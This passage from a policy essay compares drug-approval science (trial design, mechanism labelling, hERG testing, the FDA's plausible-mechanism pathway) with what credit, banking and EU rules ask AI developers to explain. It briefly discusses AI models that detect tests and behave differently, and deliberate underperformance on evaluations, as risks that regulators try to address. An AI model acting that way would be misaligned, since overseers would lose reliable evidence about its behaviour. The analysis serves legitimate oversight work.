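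Carpenter calls this kind of influence conceptual power, the ability to shape a field's vocabulary and methods. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, he gave the three phases as an example, since other countries copied them. A former FDA employee who reviewed his book for the magazine Asterisk adds that pharmacology became integral to drug development because the FDA demanded it. The reviewer also credits the agency with spreading two later safeguards. These are pre-registration, which commits researchers to a plan before they see the results, and multiplicity adjustment, which accounts for the apparent benefits that a trial measuring many outcomes will find by chance.

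The law was only partly responsible for these changes. Some companies were already using randomised trials before 1962. Funding for medical research in the United States grew from $161 million in 1950 to more than $2.5 billion in 1968, which would have produced more trials and statisticians under any law. The FDA had also been demanding more from manufacturers under the old act. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, another review of Carpenter's book, describes manufacturers' annoyance when the agency required clinical trials for lower-dose versions of drugs it had already approved.

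Still, more research money would not have made a company test a drug that was already selling well on testimonials. Most plausibly, academic and government scientists developed the method and the law made companies use it. The Asterisk review similarly describes the FDA as translating ideas from universities into enforceable requirements. This is a more realistic model for regulators than forcing the invention of a new science, because they rarely know more than the researchers do.

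*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) argues that the laws of 1938 and 1962 entrenched animal testing and helped make drug development inefficient. It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so routine tests on them would have missed the danger. This criticism does little to weaken the case for controlled trials in people. But it does show a risk for any rule about a young science, that regulators and companies will keep using an approved method after its weaknesses become clear.

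Congress reduced that risk for clinical trials by leaving "adequate" and "well-controlled" undefined. Experts could then define the terms and raise the standard as methods improved. But this left companies to guess what the FDA would accept. In the early years the agency gave them little guidance beyond explaining its rejections, because officials feared that helping to design a trial would compromise their judgement of the results. As late as 1982 the biotechnology company Genentech completed a study without asking whether the FDA would accept the outcomes it had chosen to measure, and the agency rejected the product. The FDA now discusses trial designs with companies in advance.

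### What the law asks about mechanism

A controlled trial can show that a drug works without showing why. If researchers assign enough patients at random, the two groups should be alike in everything except the treatment, including factors nobody has thought of. A large difference in recovery is then very probably due to the drug. In AI terms, a trial is a behavioural evaluation, and it is more trustworthy than most because a drug cannot detect that it is being tested and change its effects.

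According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA considers three overall questions when it reviews a new drug. Is the drug safe and effective for its proposed use, with benefits that outweigh the risks? Is the labelling appropriate? Are the manufacturing methods good enough to ensure the drug's quality? Companies have to supply a lot of biological data, including results from animal safety tests and measurements of how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. But they can answer all three questions without knowing how the drug works.

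Prescription drugs carry a label with long technical instructions for doctors, and title 21, section 201.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations prescribes what the label must contain. Subsection 12.1 of the label, headed "Mechanism of action", "must summarize what is known about the established mechanism(s) of the drug's action" at levels from the cell receptor to the whole body. If the mechanism is unknown, the subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information".

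The numbered subsection dates from a 2006 revision, but the Code of Federal Regulations (1997) already required labels to state when a drug's mode of action was unknown. FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) adds that companies must avoid speculative claims about mechanisms they have not tested.

The labelling rule only requires disclosure, so a company that has never looked for its drug's mechanism can comply by saying that the mechanism is unknown. The rule does stop companies from presenting a guess as an explanation, and it leaves a public record of what is unknown.

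### How many approved drugs have a known mechanism?

For *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs*, Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez (2013) collected the labels of 902 products that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 811 were conventional drugs and 91 were biologics, which are medicines, such as antibodies, derived from living organisms. Two researchers classified each product's mechanism of action as known, unknown or hypothesised, and a third settled disagreements.

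The mechanism was known for 67.6% of the drugs and 85.2% of the biologics. Together, these figures imply that about 276 of the 902 products, or 31%, had no established mechanism on the label. The share varied enormously between types of medicine:

| Type of medicine | Share with a known mechanism |
|---|---|
| Blood and blood-forming organs | 95.3% |
| Infections (medicines that act throughout the body) | 92.9% |
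| Muscles and skeleton | 45.0% |
| Skin | 31.4% |
| Nervous system | 19.8% |

Within these groups, the mechanism was known for only 6.3% of epilepsy drugs, 3.8% of psychoanaleptics (a class that includes antidepressants and stimulants), and none of the anti-inflammatory and antirheumatic products. Many medicines in the poorly understood classes are widely used, so the FDA's willingness to approve drugs without a known mechanism extends beyond rare diseases.

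The study is a conference abstract, and it measures what labels contain. A label can describe a mechanism as not fully understood even when researchers know a good deal about it. The study's figure for anti-inflammatory products was zero, although pharmacologists had known since the 1970s that aspirin and similar drugs block the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Araujo and colleagues also took some labels from websites rather than from past editions of a reference book, so some of the mechanisms they counted as known may have been discovered after approval. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they hardly weaken the conclusion that the FDA has approved many drugs without an established mechanism.

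Araujo and colleagues also found that drugs withdrawn over safety were not significantly more or less likely to have a known mechanism. This result is much too weak to show that understanding a drug does not make it safer. The abstract doesn't give the number of withdrawals, but it was probably small, so the analysis could easily have missed a substantial effect. If there were 25 withdrawals, and about 69% of all the products had a known mechanism, the share among the withdrawn ones would have to be below roughly 51% or above 87% for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

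The authors believe that missing information about mechanisms could cause safety problems, and they want the FDA to encourage companies to keep investigating after approval. Their comparison does not support that belief either. It includes only drugs that had already passed their safety tests. If knowing the mechanism helps companies abandon dangerous compounds early, those compounds never reached the market and could not appear in the data.

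## What made drug companies study mechanisms, and does the lesson carry over to AI?

About 69% of the products in Araujo and colleagues' sample had a known mechanism of action, although no law required anyone to find it. Most of this knowledge came from publicly funded research and from companies that used it to design new drugs. Regulators demanded it only in a few narrow areas, usually after patients had died.

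### Public research and commercial use

*Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016* (Cleary et al., 2018) examined the 210 new drugs that the FDA approved in those years. The US National Institutes of Health had funded published research connected with every one of them, at a total cost of more than $100 billion. Over 90% of the money went to research on the drugs' targets, the molecules in the body that they act on, rather than on the drugs themselves. This count is generous because it includes research on a target even if the company didn't use that research. But it makes sense that the public paid, because a company gains little from knowledge that its rivals can use for free.

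Public research can also be very slow. Doctors knew by the end of 1961 that thalidomide caused birth defects, but Ito, Handa and colleagues in Japan did not identify the protein responsible, cereblon, until 2010. Cereblon helps mark other proteins for destruction, and thalidomide changes which ones it marks. In 2018 two research groups found that thalidomide causes it to mark SALL4, which embryos need to form limbs. Mouse cereblon and SALL4 differ slightly from the human versions, which helps explain why thalidomide does not harm mouse embryos.

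The FDA had already approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer when researchers identified cereblon, the protein through which it causes birth defects, in 2010. The approvals came with strict rules to keep the drug away from pregnant women, and to write those rules, the agency only had to know that it caused birth defects. The discovery was more useful to companies, which now design drugs that use cereblon to destroy proteins involved in disease.

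Companies choose to study mechanisms when doing so helps them find drugs or run cheaper trials. According to *Personalized medicine, scientific revolution or self-serving illusion*, the first chemotherapy drugs came largely from observation. Many later cancer drugs target a specific molecular fault. Trastuzumab, for example, acts on HER2, a protein that about one in five breast cancers overproduce. If only those patients benefit, including all breast cancer patients in a trial would cut the average benefit to a fifth. The trial would then need about 25 times as many patients to detect it, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

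Understanding a disease also makes failure less likely. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in development if human genetics linked their target to the disease. By contrast, researchers poorly understand the biology of the lung disease COPD. *From Signal to Certainty* gives the estimated chance of a COPD drug reaching the market as 16%, the lowest of 11 major disease areas.

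Still, companies do not wait for an explanation if they can find a drug without one. *How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) covers the first-of-their-kind drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Among the small-molecule drugs, 28 came from screening compounds for a useful effect and 17 from work on a known target.

### Heart rhythms and the hERG channel

Regulators did demand one kind of mechanistic evidence from nearly every company, because of drugs such as terfenadine, an antihistamine that went on sale in the United States in 1985. In 1990 doctors described a 39-year-old woman who had developed a dangerous heart rhythm after taking terfenadine with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug.

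An electrical change makes the heart's muscle cells contract with each heartbeat, and the cells then reset as potassium flows out of them. The QT interval on a heart trace is how long this takes in the main pumping chambers. If a drug slows the potassium outflow, the interval lengthens, and a new electrical surge can begin before the cells have fully reset. This can set off torsades de pointes, a fast, irregular rhythm that sometimes causes sudden death.

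Clinical trials are poor at detecting such rare harm. If a drug kills one in 50,000 patients, trials that give it to a total of 3,000 people have only about a 6% chance of recording even one death. The harm becomes visible after millions of people have taken the drug. By the end of 1999, the FDA had received 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms in people taking the heartburn drug cisapride, including 80 deaths. Terfenadine's maker withdrew it from the US market in 1998, and the makers of cisapride and another antihistamine, astemizole, soon did the same.

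The explanation came from research unrelated to antihistamines. Geneticists had named a fruit fly gene "ether-à-go-go" because flies with a faulty copy shook their legs under ether. In 1994 researchers found a related human gene, hERG. The next year a University of Utah group studying families prone to sudden cardiac death showed that mutations in hERG can cause an inherited form of long QT interval. The group also showed that the gene encodes a potassium channel that helps heart cells reset. In 1996 another group showed that terfenadine blocks this channel.

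Regulators now had something to test for, and in 2005 the ICH, where regulators and the drug industry agree on common guidelines, adopted two guidelines on this problem. Under S7B, companies measure in the laboratory whether a compound blocks the hERG current and check its effect on the QT interval in animals. Under E14, they usually run a "thorough QT study", in which volunteers take the drug, a placebo and a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly. The result counts as negative if the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, an average lengthening of 10 milliseconds or more. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them has to satisfy regulators another way.

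They largely achieved their purpose. Sager and colleagues (2014), who wanted to replace much of this testing, acknowledged that it had kept drugs with an unexpected risk of torsades off the market, but objected that it also kept out safe ones. Blocking hERG is only part of the mechanism. The heart drug verapamil blocks the channel strongly but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks the calcium current that would start the extra surge. A company that discovered verapamil today might drop it after the first laboratory test. Nobody knows how many good drugs have been lost this way, because companies seldom publish data on compounds they abandon early.

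In 2013 the FDA and its partners launched the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay, or CiPA, to test the mechanism more fully. Laboratories measure a drug's effect on several channels and feed the results into a computer model of a human heart cell, which estimates the risk of torsades. Heart cells grown from human stem cells and heart traces from early trials serve as checks. The team calibrated the model on 12 drugs of known risk and then tested it on 16 others, where it performed well. Regulators took 17 years to begin correcting a flaw that verapamil had made obvious from the start. In 2022 the ICH added guidance on how companies could use such evidence, but the hERG test remained central.

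### Liver enzymes

Terfenadine was dangerous with ketoconazole because ketoconazole blocks CYP3A4, an enzyme in the liver and gut. The enzyme normally converts almost all of the terfenadine into a harmless substance before it reaches the heart. With the enzyme blocked, terfenadine builds up in the blood. The maker later sold the harmless substance, fexofenadine, as an allergy drug.

Regulators could not sensibly have asked companies to test every combination of drugs, because a thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs. But a small number of enzymes break down most medicines, so a company can test its drug against each enzyme and predict which combinations will cause trouble. The FDA issued its first guidance on such laboratory studies in 1997. Under the current international guideline, M12, which the ICH adopted in 2024, a company generally follows up with a study in people if a single enzyme accounts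 for at least a quarter of the drug's elimination.

Drug interactions are probably the best argument in drug regulation for demanding knowledge of mechanisms, because that knowledge lets companies predict the effects of drug combinations they have never tried. The demand is also narrow. A company has to find out which enzymes break down its drug, but it can sell an antidepressant without knowing why the drug relieves depression.

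### Credit for knowing the mechanism

Regulators can also reward companies for understanding how a drug works without requiring it. Since 1997, US law has let the FDA accept one good trial plus "confirmatory evidence" instead of two trials, and that evidence can include evidence about the drug's mechanism.

Some invented figures show why this is reasonable. Suppose a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of a positive trial, and a drug that works has a 90% chance. Perhaps one in ten drugs with little science behind them works, compared with perhaps half of those with a well-understood mechanism.

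| Evidence | Chance that the drug works |
|---|---|
| Little science, one positive trial | 80% |
| Well-understood mechanism, one positive trial | 97% |
| Little science, two positive trials | 99% |

A good mechanism provides most of the evidence that a second trial would, if drugs with a good mechanism really are more likely to work. Companies and regulators can easily overestimate how much more likely.

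In February 2026 the FDA's leaders signalled that a single trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default for approval, even for common diseases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026) expected the change to put more weight on biological plausibility. *From Signal to Certainty* objects that single trials have worked well for cancer drugs partly because those drugs had well-defined mechanisms, which COPD drugs rarely have.

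The FDA has gone furthest for treatments designed for one patient or a handful. *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (Prasad and Makary, 2025) set out the idea while Prasad ran the agency's centre for biologics and Makary was its commissioner. Its example was a baby known as KJ, born in 2024 with a metabolic disorder that affects about one person in 1.3 million. Researchers designed a gene-editing treatment for his mutation, and the FDA allowed them to use it after a week's review. *FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies to Treat Rare Diseases* (2026), an account by OTS, a professional society, reports that the treatment had edited 42% of liver cells in mice and that KJ's parents say he is thriving.

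Nobody can run a randomised trial with one patient. Prasad and Makary instead described five conditions:

1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that abnormality or its immediate effects.
3. Doctors know how the disease progresses without treatment.
4. Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target.
5. The patient's health improves, by more than chance fluctuation could explain.

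The fifth condition prevents a company from winning approval with a good theory alone. Knowing the mechanism makes it easier to attribute an improvement to the treatment when there is no control group. After approval, the company must keep looking for unintended edits and check that the benefit lasts, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) explains.

The FDA followed the article with draft guidance in February 2026. Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that the draft does not change the legal standard, so a company still needs at least one adequate and well-controlled study, which may be the first study in people. The article had suggested using the pathway for some common diseases. The draft focuses on diseases with too few patients for a randomised trial, although an FDA official said at its launch that common diseases could qualify.

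By late 2026 the pathway was still provisional. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is labelled "Not for implementation". In October the agency published a second draft, on gene-editing treatments, and took comments until 27 November. According to *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary by the trade association MichBio, one approval could cover versions of a treatment for different mutations in the same gene, if they stay within limits set in advance. The company would test each version for unintended edits but might not need a new clinical trial. Prasad and Makary, who proposed the pathway, have both left the FDA, Prasad in April and Makary in May. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the Trump administration has since withdrawn its nominee for commissioner.

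Critics mostly worry that the FDA will use the pathway too widely. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch points to four approved Sarepta drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. All had a plausible mechanism, but according to OTS, none has shown a clinical benefit in trials. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Lynch and Steven Joffe support the approach for treatments made for one or a few patients but want the final guidance to limit it to those treatments.

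### London's case for unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London draws a lesson from medicine that counts against requiring developers to understand their models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. He thinks they were right to rely on both. Because theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, he trusts a careful test of whether a treatment works more than an explanation of why it should. He concludes that it would be a mistake to choose explainable medical AI systems over more accurate ones.

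The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, run around 1990, supports him. Patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The mechanism was plausible, and the drugs did suppress the extra beats, but 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A regulator that accepted the explanation in place of the trial would have approved drugs that more than doubled the death rate.

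The main reply is that some models already behave differently when they detect a test, which a drug cannot do. Drug trials can mislead too, for example when patients later take the drug with ketoconazole, but a company can reduce that problem by making its trial more like ordinary use. If a model responds to signs of testing, more realistic tests help only as long as it cannot distinguish them from ordinary use.

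London was also writing about systems that do a particular job, such as diagnosing a disease from a scan. He recommended limiting them to tasks for which someone has tested their accuracy, but nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything people ask of it. His argument is therefore persuasive for a narrow system with no incentive to deceive, and much weaker for a frontier model, where one would like to know what it will do in untested situations. His warning about explanations still applies to frontier models, because a developer's account of its model could be convincing but wrong, like the theory about extra heartbeats.

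### Where approval regulation fits AI badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what drug approval depends on besides the law. Carpenter is the FDA historian whose account of the 1962 amendments appears above. The paper defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to block the product. Drug companies cooperate partly because they will later seek approval for other products, and a good reputation with the regulator can speed up that approval. The same incentive could work for AI developers, who also keep releasing new models.

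Other conditions are harder to reproduce for AI. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can pool data from thousands of patients who took it. Anyone with access to a model's weights can retrain it, and a company can connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product that needs its own approval. The FDA's October draft addresses a similar problem by limiting how much a treatment may vary, but this is possible because scientists know what each component does. An AI developer would need comparable knowledge to show that a change had not affected the safety-relevant parts of its model.

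Drug regulators also know where to look for harm. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability, whereas some harms people fear from AI have never happened. Testers tend to check for the dangers they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Approval just before release might also come too late for AI, because someone could steal an unreleased model, whereas an abandoned drug on a shelf is fairly harmless.

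Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their research once a product is on sale. By 2013, companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies they had promised when the agency approved their drugs in 2008. Carpenter and Ezell do not think any of these problems proves that approval cannot work for AI. Governments could create some of the missing conditions, for instance by detecting large training runs through the computing power they use.

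Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, make a more fundamental objection. They argue that safety tests for cars and drugs work because causal knowledge links the test to later use. Physics implies that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds. In drug trials, researchers know that factors such as body weight affect the dose, so they can choose patients who represent later users. For deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, regulators have no such theory for deciding which test cases are representative.

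Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", the toy might pass by refusing any request with that word, and then explain how to build a bomb to a child who phrases the question differently. They conclude that no benchmark of any size can show how a model will behave in future. They would require human oversight wherever a malfunction could be serious, and warning labels elsewhere.

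The conclusion is too strong. If a developer tests a model on a large random sample of real requests, the failure rate will be a good estimate of the rate on similar requests, even without a theory of the model, just as a drug trial can give good estimates without a known mechanism. The estimate becomes less reliable when use differs from the test, when the failures that matter are too rare to show up in it, or when the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that developers then need some causal knowledge. Drug regulators have a lot of causal knowledge about the human body, even when they know little about the drug.

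### What AI regulators could borrow

The hERG rule is a better precedent for an understanding requirement than the efficacy rule of 1962, because it required companies to measure something about how a drug acts. It also addressed a harm that ordinary trials were too small to detect, and rare but disastrous behaviour by an AI model poses the same problem. But regulators could write the rule only because scientists had already found the channel and laboratories had a fairly cheap way to test for it. The rule made companies use existing science, much as the 1962 law made them use controlled trials. The case gives no reason to think that regulators could have brought about the discovery by demanding it in 1985.

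Drug companies also benefited from the human heart staying the same, because once researchers understood the hERG channel, companies could use the same test on every new compound for decades. AI developers train new models all the time, and a mechanism that researchers find in one may work differently or be absent in the next. But an AI model is much easier to study than a patient, because researchers can alter any part of it and repeat the experiment as often as they like without hurting anyone. So it may take less time to find a mechanism in a model than it took to find cereblon, but the finding may also go out of date sooner.

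AI developers probably have less commercial incentive than drug companies to study mechanisms. A failed drug trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company will pay for knowledge that predicts failure. An AI developer can run thousands of tests on a model in a day. If the model does badly, the developer can often adjust the training and test again without learning why. Understanding the model does help when a fault is hard to remove by trial and error, but developers have less reason than drug companies do to seek that understanding before a fault appears.

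A regulator might strengthen that incentive by giving developers credit for understanding their models. It could, for example, accept fewer tests from a developer that had found the mechanism behind a dangerous behaviour and shown that removing that mechanism stopped the behaviour. Drug companies value such credit because the law would otherwise make them run another expensive trial. An AI regulator would first have to require tests expensive enough that developers wanted to avoid them.

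## What do existing laws and bills ask AI developers to explain?

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, so lending has the longest record of a legal duty to explain automated decisions. EU data law extends a similar duty to other automated decisions about people. The rules for frontier models are much newer and mostly require tests, plans and reports. None requires developers to find out how their models work, though the EU's code of practice could require more as the science improves.

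### Reasons for refusing a loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Since Congress amended it in 1976, customers have been entitled to a statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses their application, closes their account or worsens its terms. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted the explanations to help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

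The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the act, explains what counts as a reason in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). A lender must give the main factors that its system actually scored, not just say that the applicant's score was too low. If the age of the applicant's car was one of those factors, the notice must mention it, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. However, the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

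This is easy with a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an applicant needs 240 points and gets 190:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for approved applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| Income | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 50 | 5 |
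| Total | 190 | 280 | 90 |

The lender can name the two largest shortfalls, credit history and credit use. It may not know why people with short credit histories default more often, and the law does not require it to find out.

In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on others. A model might refuse only applicants who have both a short credit history and a recent change of address. Changing either fact would reverse the decision, so there is no obvious way to measure how much each contributed. A lender can name both, but when hundreds of factors interact, it has to estimate which ones mattered most.

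In 2022 the CFPB took the view that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing an applicant, and that not understanding its own methods was no defence. This ban is the strictest form such a duty could take, but the explanation it requires is modest. For each decision, the lender must name the inputs that counted against the applicant, but it need not explain how the model turned those inputs into a refusal.

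The CFPB's guidance gives only indirect evidence on whether the duty changed lenders' models. The agency probably wouldn't have needed to warn lenders about black boxes if the duty had pushed them all towards simple models. It noted that some lenders were instead using "post-hoc" methods, which estimate after the fact which inputs mattered. These methods only approximate the model, and the CFPB warned that lenders might be unable to check the approximation if the model was hard to interpret.

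A second warning was about standard reasons. The regulation includes a sample form with a checklist of reasons, but a lender may not tick the closest one if it isn't the real reason. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) is about the use of these forms, which suggests that the agency saw routine box-ticking as a problem. Both documents are legal warnings, not surveys of lenders, so they cannot show how common either practice was. They do show that a lender could keep using a complex model and still send notices that looked specific.

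In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it was cutting back enforcement and would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden of compliance. The act and the regulation remain in force, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, but the withdrawal removed the agency's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse for failing to give them.

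The CFPB's regulation also changed on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that disadvantaging a protected group no longer makes a neutral practice illegal under the revised regulation. NCLC lists three major changes, none of them to the notices. But lenders have lost one reason to examine whether their models work against particular groups, which the notices alone would rarely reveal.

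### Banks' checks on their own models

Bank supervisors have come closer to asking why a model should work. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. One of its tests, "conceptual soundness", concerned the reasoning behind a model's design.

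Suppose a bank builds a model to predict mortgage defaults from data collected during an economic boom. The bank could compare the predictions with what borrowers later did, which supervisors call outcomes analysis, and the model might do well as long as the boom lasted. A reviewer checking conceptual soundness would ask whether the designers had included data from a recession and whether the model accounted for how job losses affect repayments. The answers would help the reviewer judge whether the model is likely to work in untested conditions, which is also what a regulator would want to learn from an explanation of a frontier model.

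The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps conceptual soundness, which it describes as an assessment of the model's design and construction and the tests run during development. It accepts that evaluating a model's theory may be impractical for some models, and suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. A bank can choose either, although interpretability measures might reveal something about how the model reaches its answers, while comparing it with another model may show only that the two usually agree.

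The new guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor handling of models makes the bank unsafe or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, so a bank that uses a frontier model to answer customers or process documents has to work out suitable controls itself.

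The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. For now, the models that are hardest to explain have the least specific guidance. The agencies may have had good reason not to apply a test designed for statistical models to a chatbot, but their decision shows that a duty to understand models can lapse where existing methods of meeting it stop working.

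### The EU right to an explanation

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) notes that calling this a right to explanation is not quite accurate. For years it was unclear how much a company had to reveal.

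The EU's Court of Justice gave a fairly specific answer in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused the customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least had not adequately explained why it could not. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to provide.

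The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that a full description of every step would not be enough either. EU law therefore already distinguishes between access to a calculation and a usable explanation of it.

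The court suggested that a company might tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if her income had been €300 a month higher. She can then check whether the company has her income right. But the company can find this out by changing one number and running the model again, without knowing what happens inside. A company could therefore meet this part of the duty even if its model were a complete black box.

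The ruling's treatment of trade secrets may matter more. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot set a general rule that withholds such information. AI developers would probably also cite trade secrecy to object to an understanding requirement, and the same procedure could let a regulator or court examine their evidence without publishing it.

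The right is still in force, but the European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal to weaken that article. In July 2026 the law firm Freshfields expected an agreement on the wider package in the first half of 2027.

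The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation of the part a "high-risk" AI system played in a decision. It also requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This duty could help with the problem, mentioned earlier, that organisations required to explain a decision often lack the evidence to do so. But it is not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 delayed the requirements for systems used in areas such as credit and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a new date of 2 August 2028.

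### What binds frontier developers in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are binding, but none requires the developer to explain the model's internal workings.

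In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. Its list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 55.

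The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* formally makes release conditional. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification in a report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. This resembles the 1962 drug law, but an important difference is that the developer writes the criteria and decides whether its model meets them, whereas the FDA makes that decision for drugs.

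Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A developer whose justification rests on good behaviour in tests would have to consider whether it fails if the model can recognise a test. An honest answer might reveal how little the developer knows about why the model behaves well. But the developer could still release the model if it could justify the remaining risk.

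### Does the Code require anyone to look inside?

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, simulations, attempts to provoke dangerous conduct, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. A developer could do all of these without examining the features or circuits inside the model.

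The clearest reference to model internals is in Appendix 3.4, which covers the resources that evaluators need. The developer must give them adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Gradients measure how the output would change if an activation or weight changed slightly, and logits are the raw scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next word. Someone doing mechanistic interpretability would need much of this material.

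The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose. An evaluator who wanted to examine a model's internals would therefore have a reasonable case for access only if the evaluation required it. The developer must also consider the security risks of providing access. The appendix doesn't require evaluators to use the activations or reach any conclusion about them. Developers must generally hire outside evaluators and give them adequate access on the same terms, but they may proceed without them if they search early and find none.

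Appendix 3.2 also requires evaluations to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. The Code's glossary lists written reasoning that is representative of the model's "inner workings" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. This is close to a demand for faithful explanations, which describe the process that really produced the output, but a developer can show soundness in other ways, such as large samples and repeated tests. Anthropic's work on desperation also showed that a developer cannot simply assume the reasoning is representative.

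Appendix 1.3.3 lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as one of 13 possible sources of systemic risk, alongside others such as the number of users and weak security. A signatory has to consider these sources when it identifies risks, so it ought to ask whether its ignorance of how a model works makes, say, loss of control more likely, and include any such increase in its risk estimate. The appendix does not set a minimum level of explainability, so the developer could respond with closer monitoring or a larger safety margin without making the model easier to understand.

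The Code comes closest to requiring a causal explanation in its rules on serious incidents. Measure 9.2 calls for a "root cause analysis" that covers the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs. The developer must investigate, but it reports only to the best of its knowledge and may record that information is missing. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, and does not have to include the analysis, which the developer can add in later reports. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

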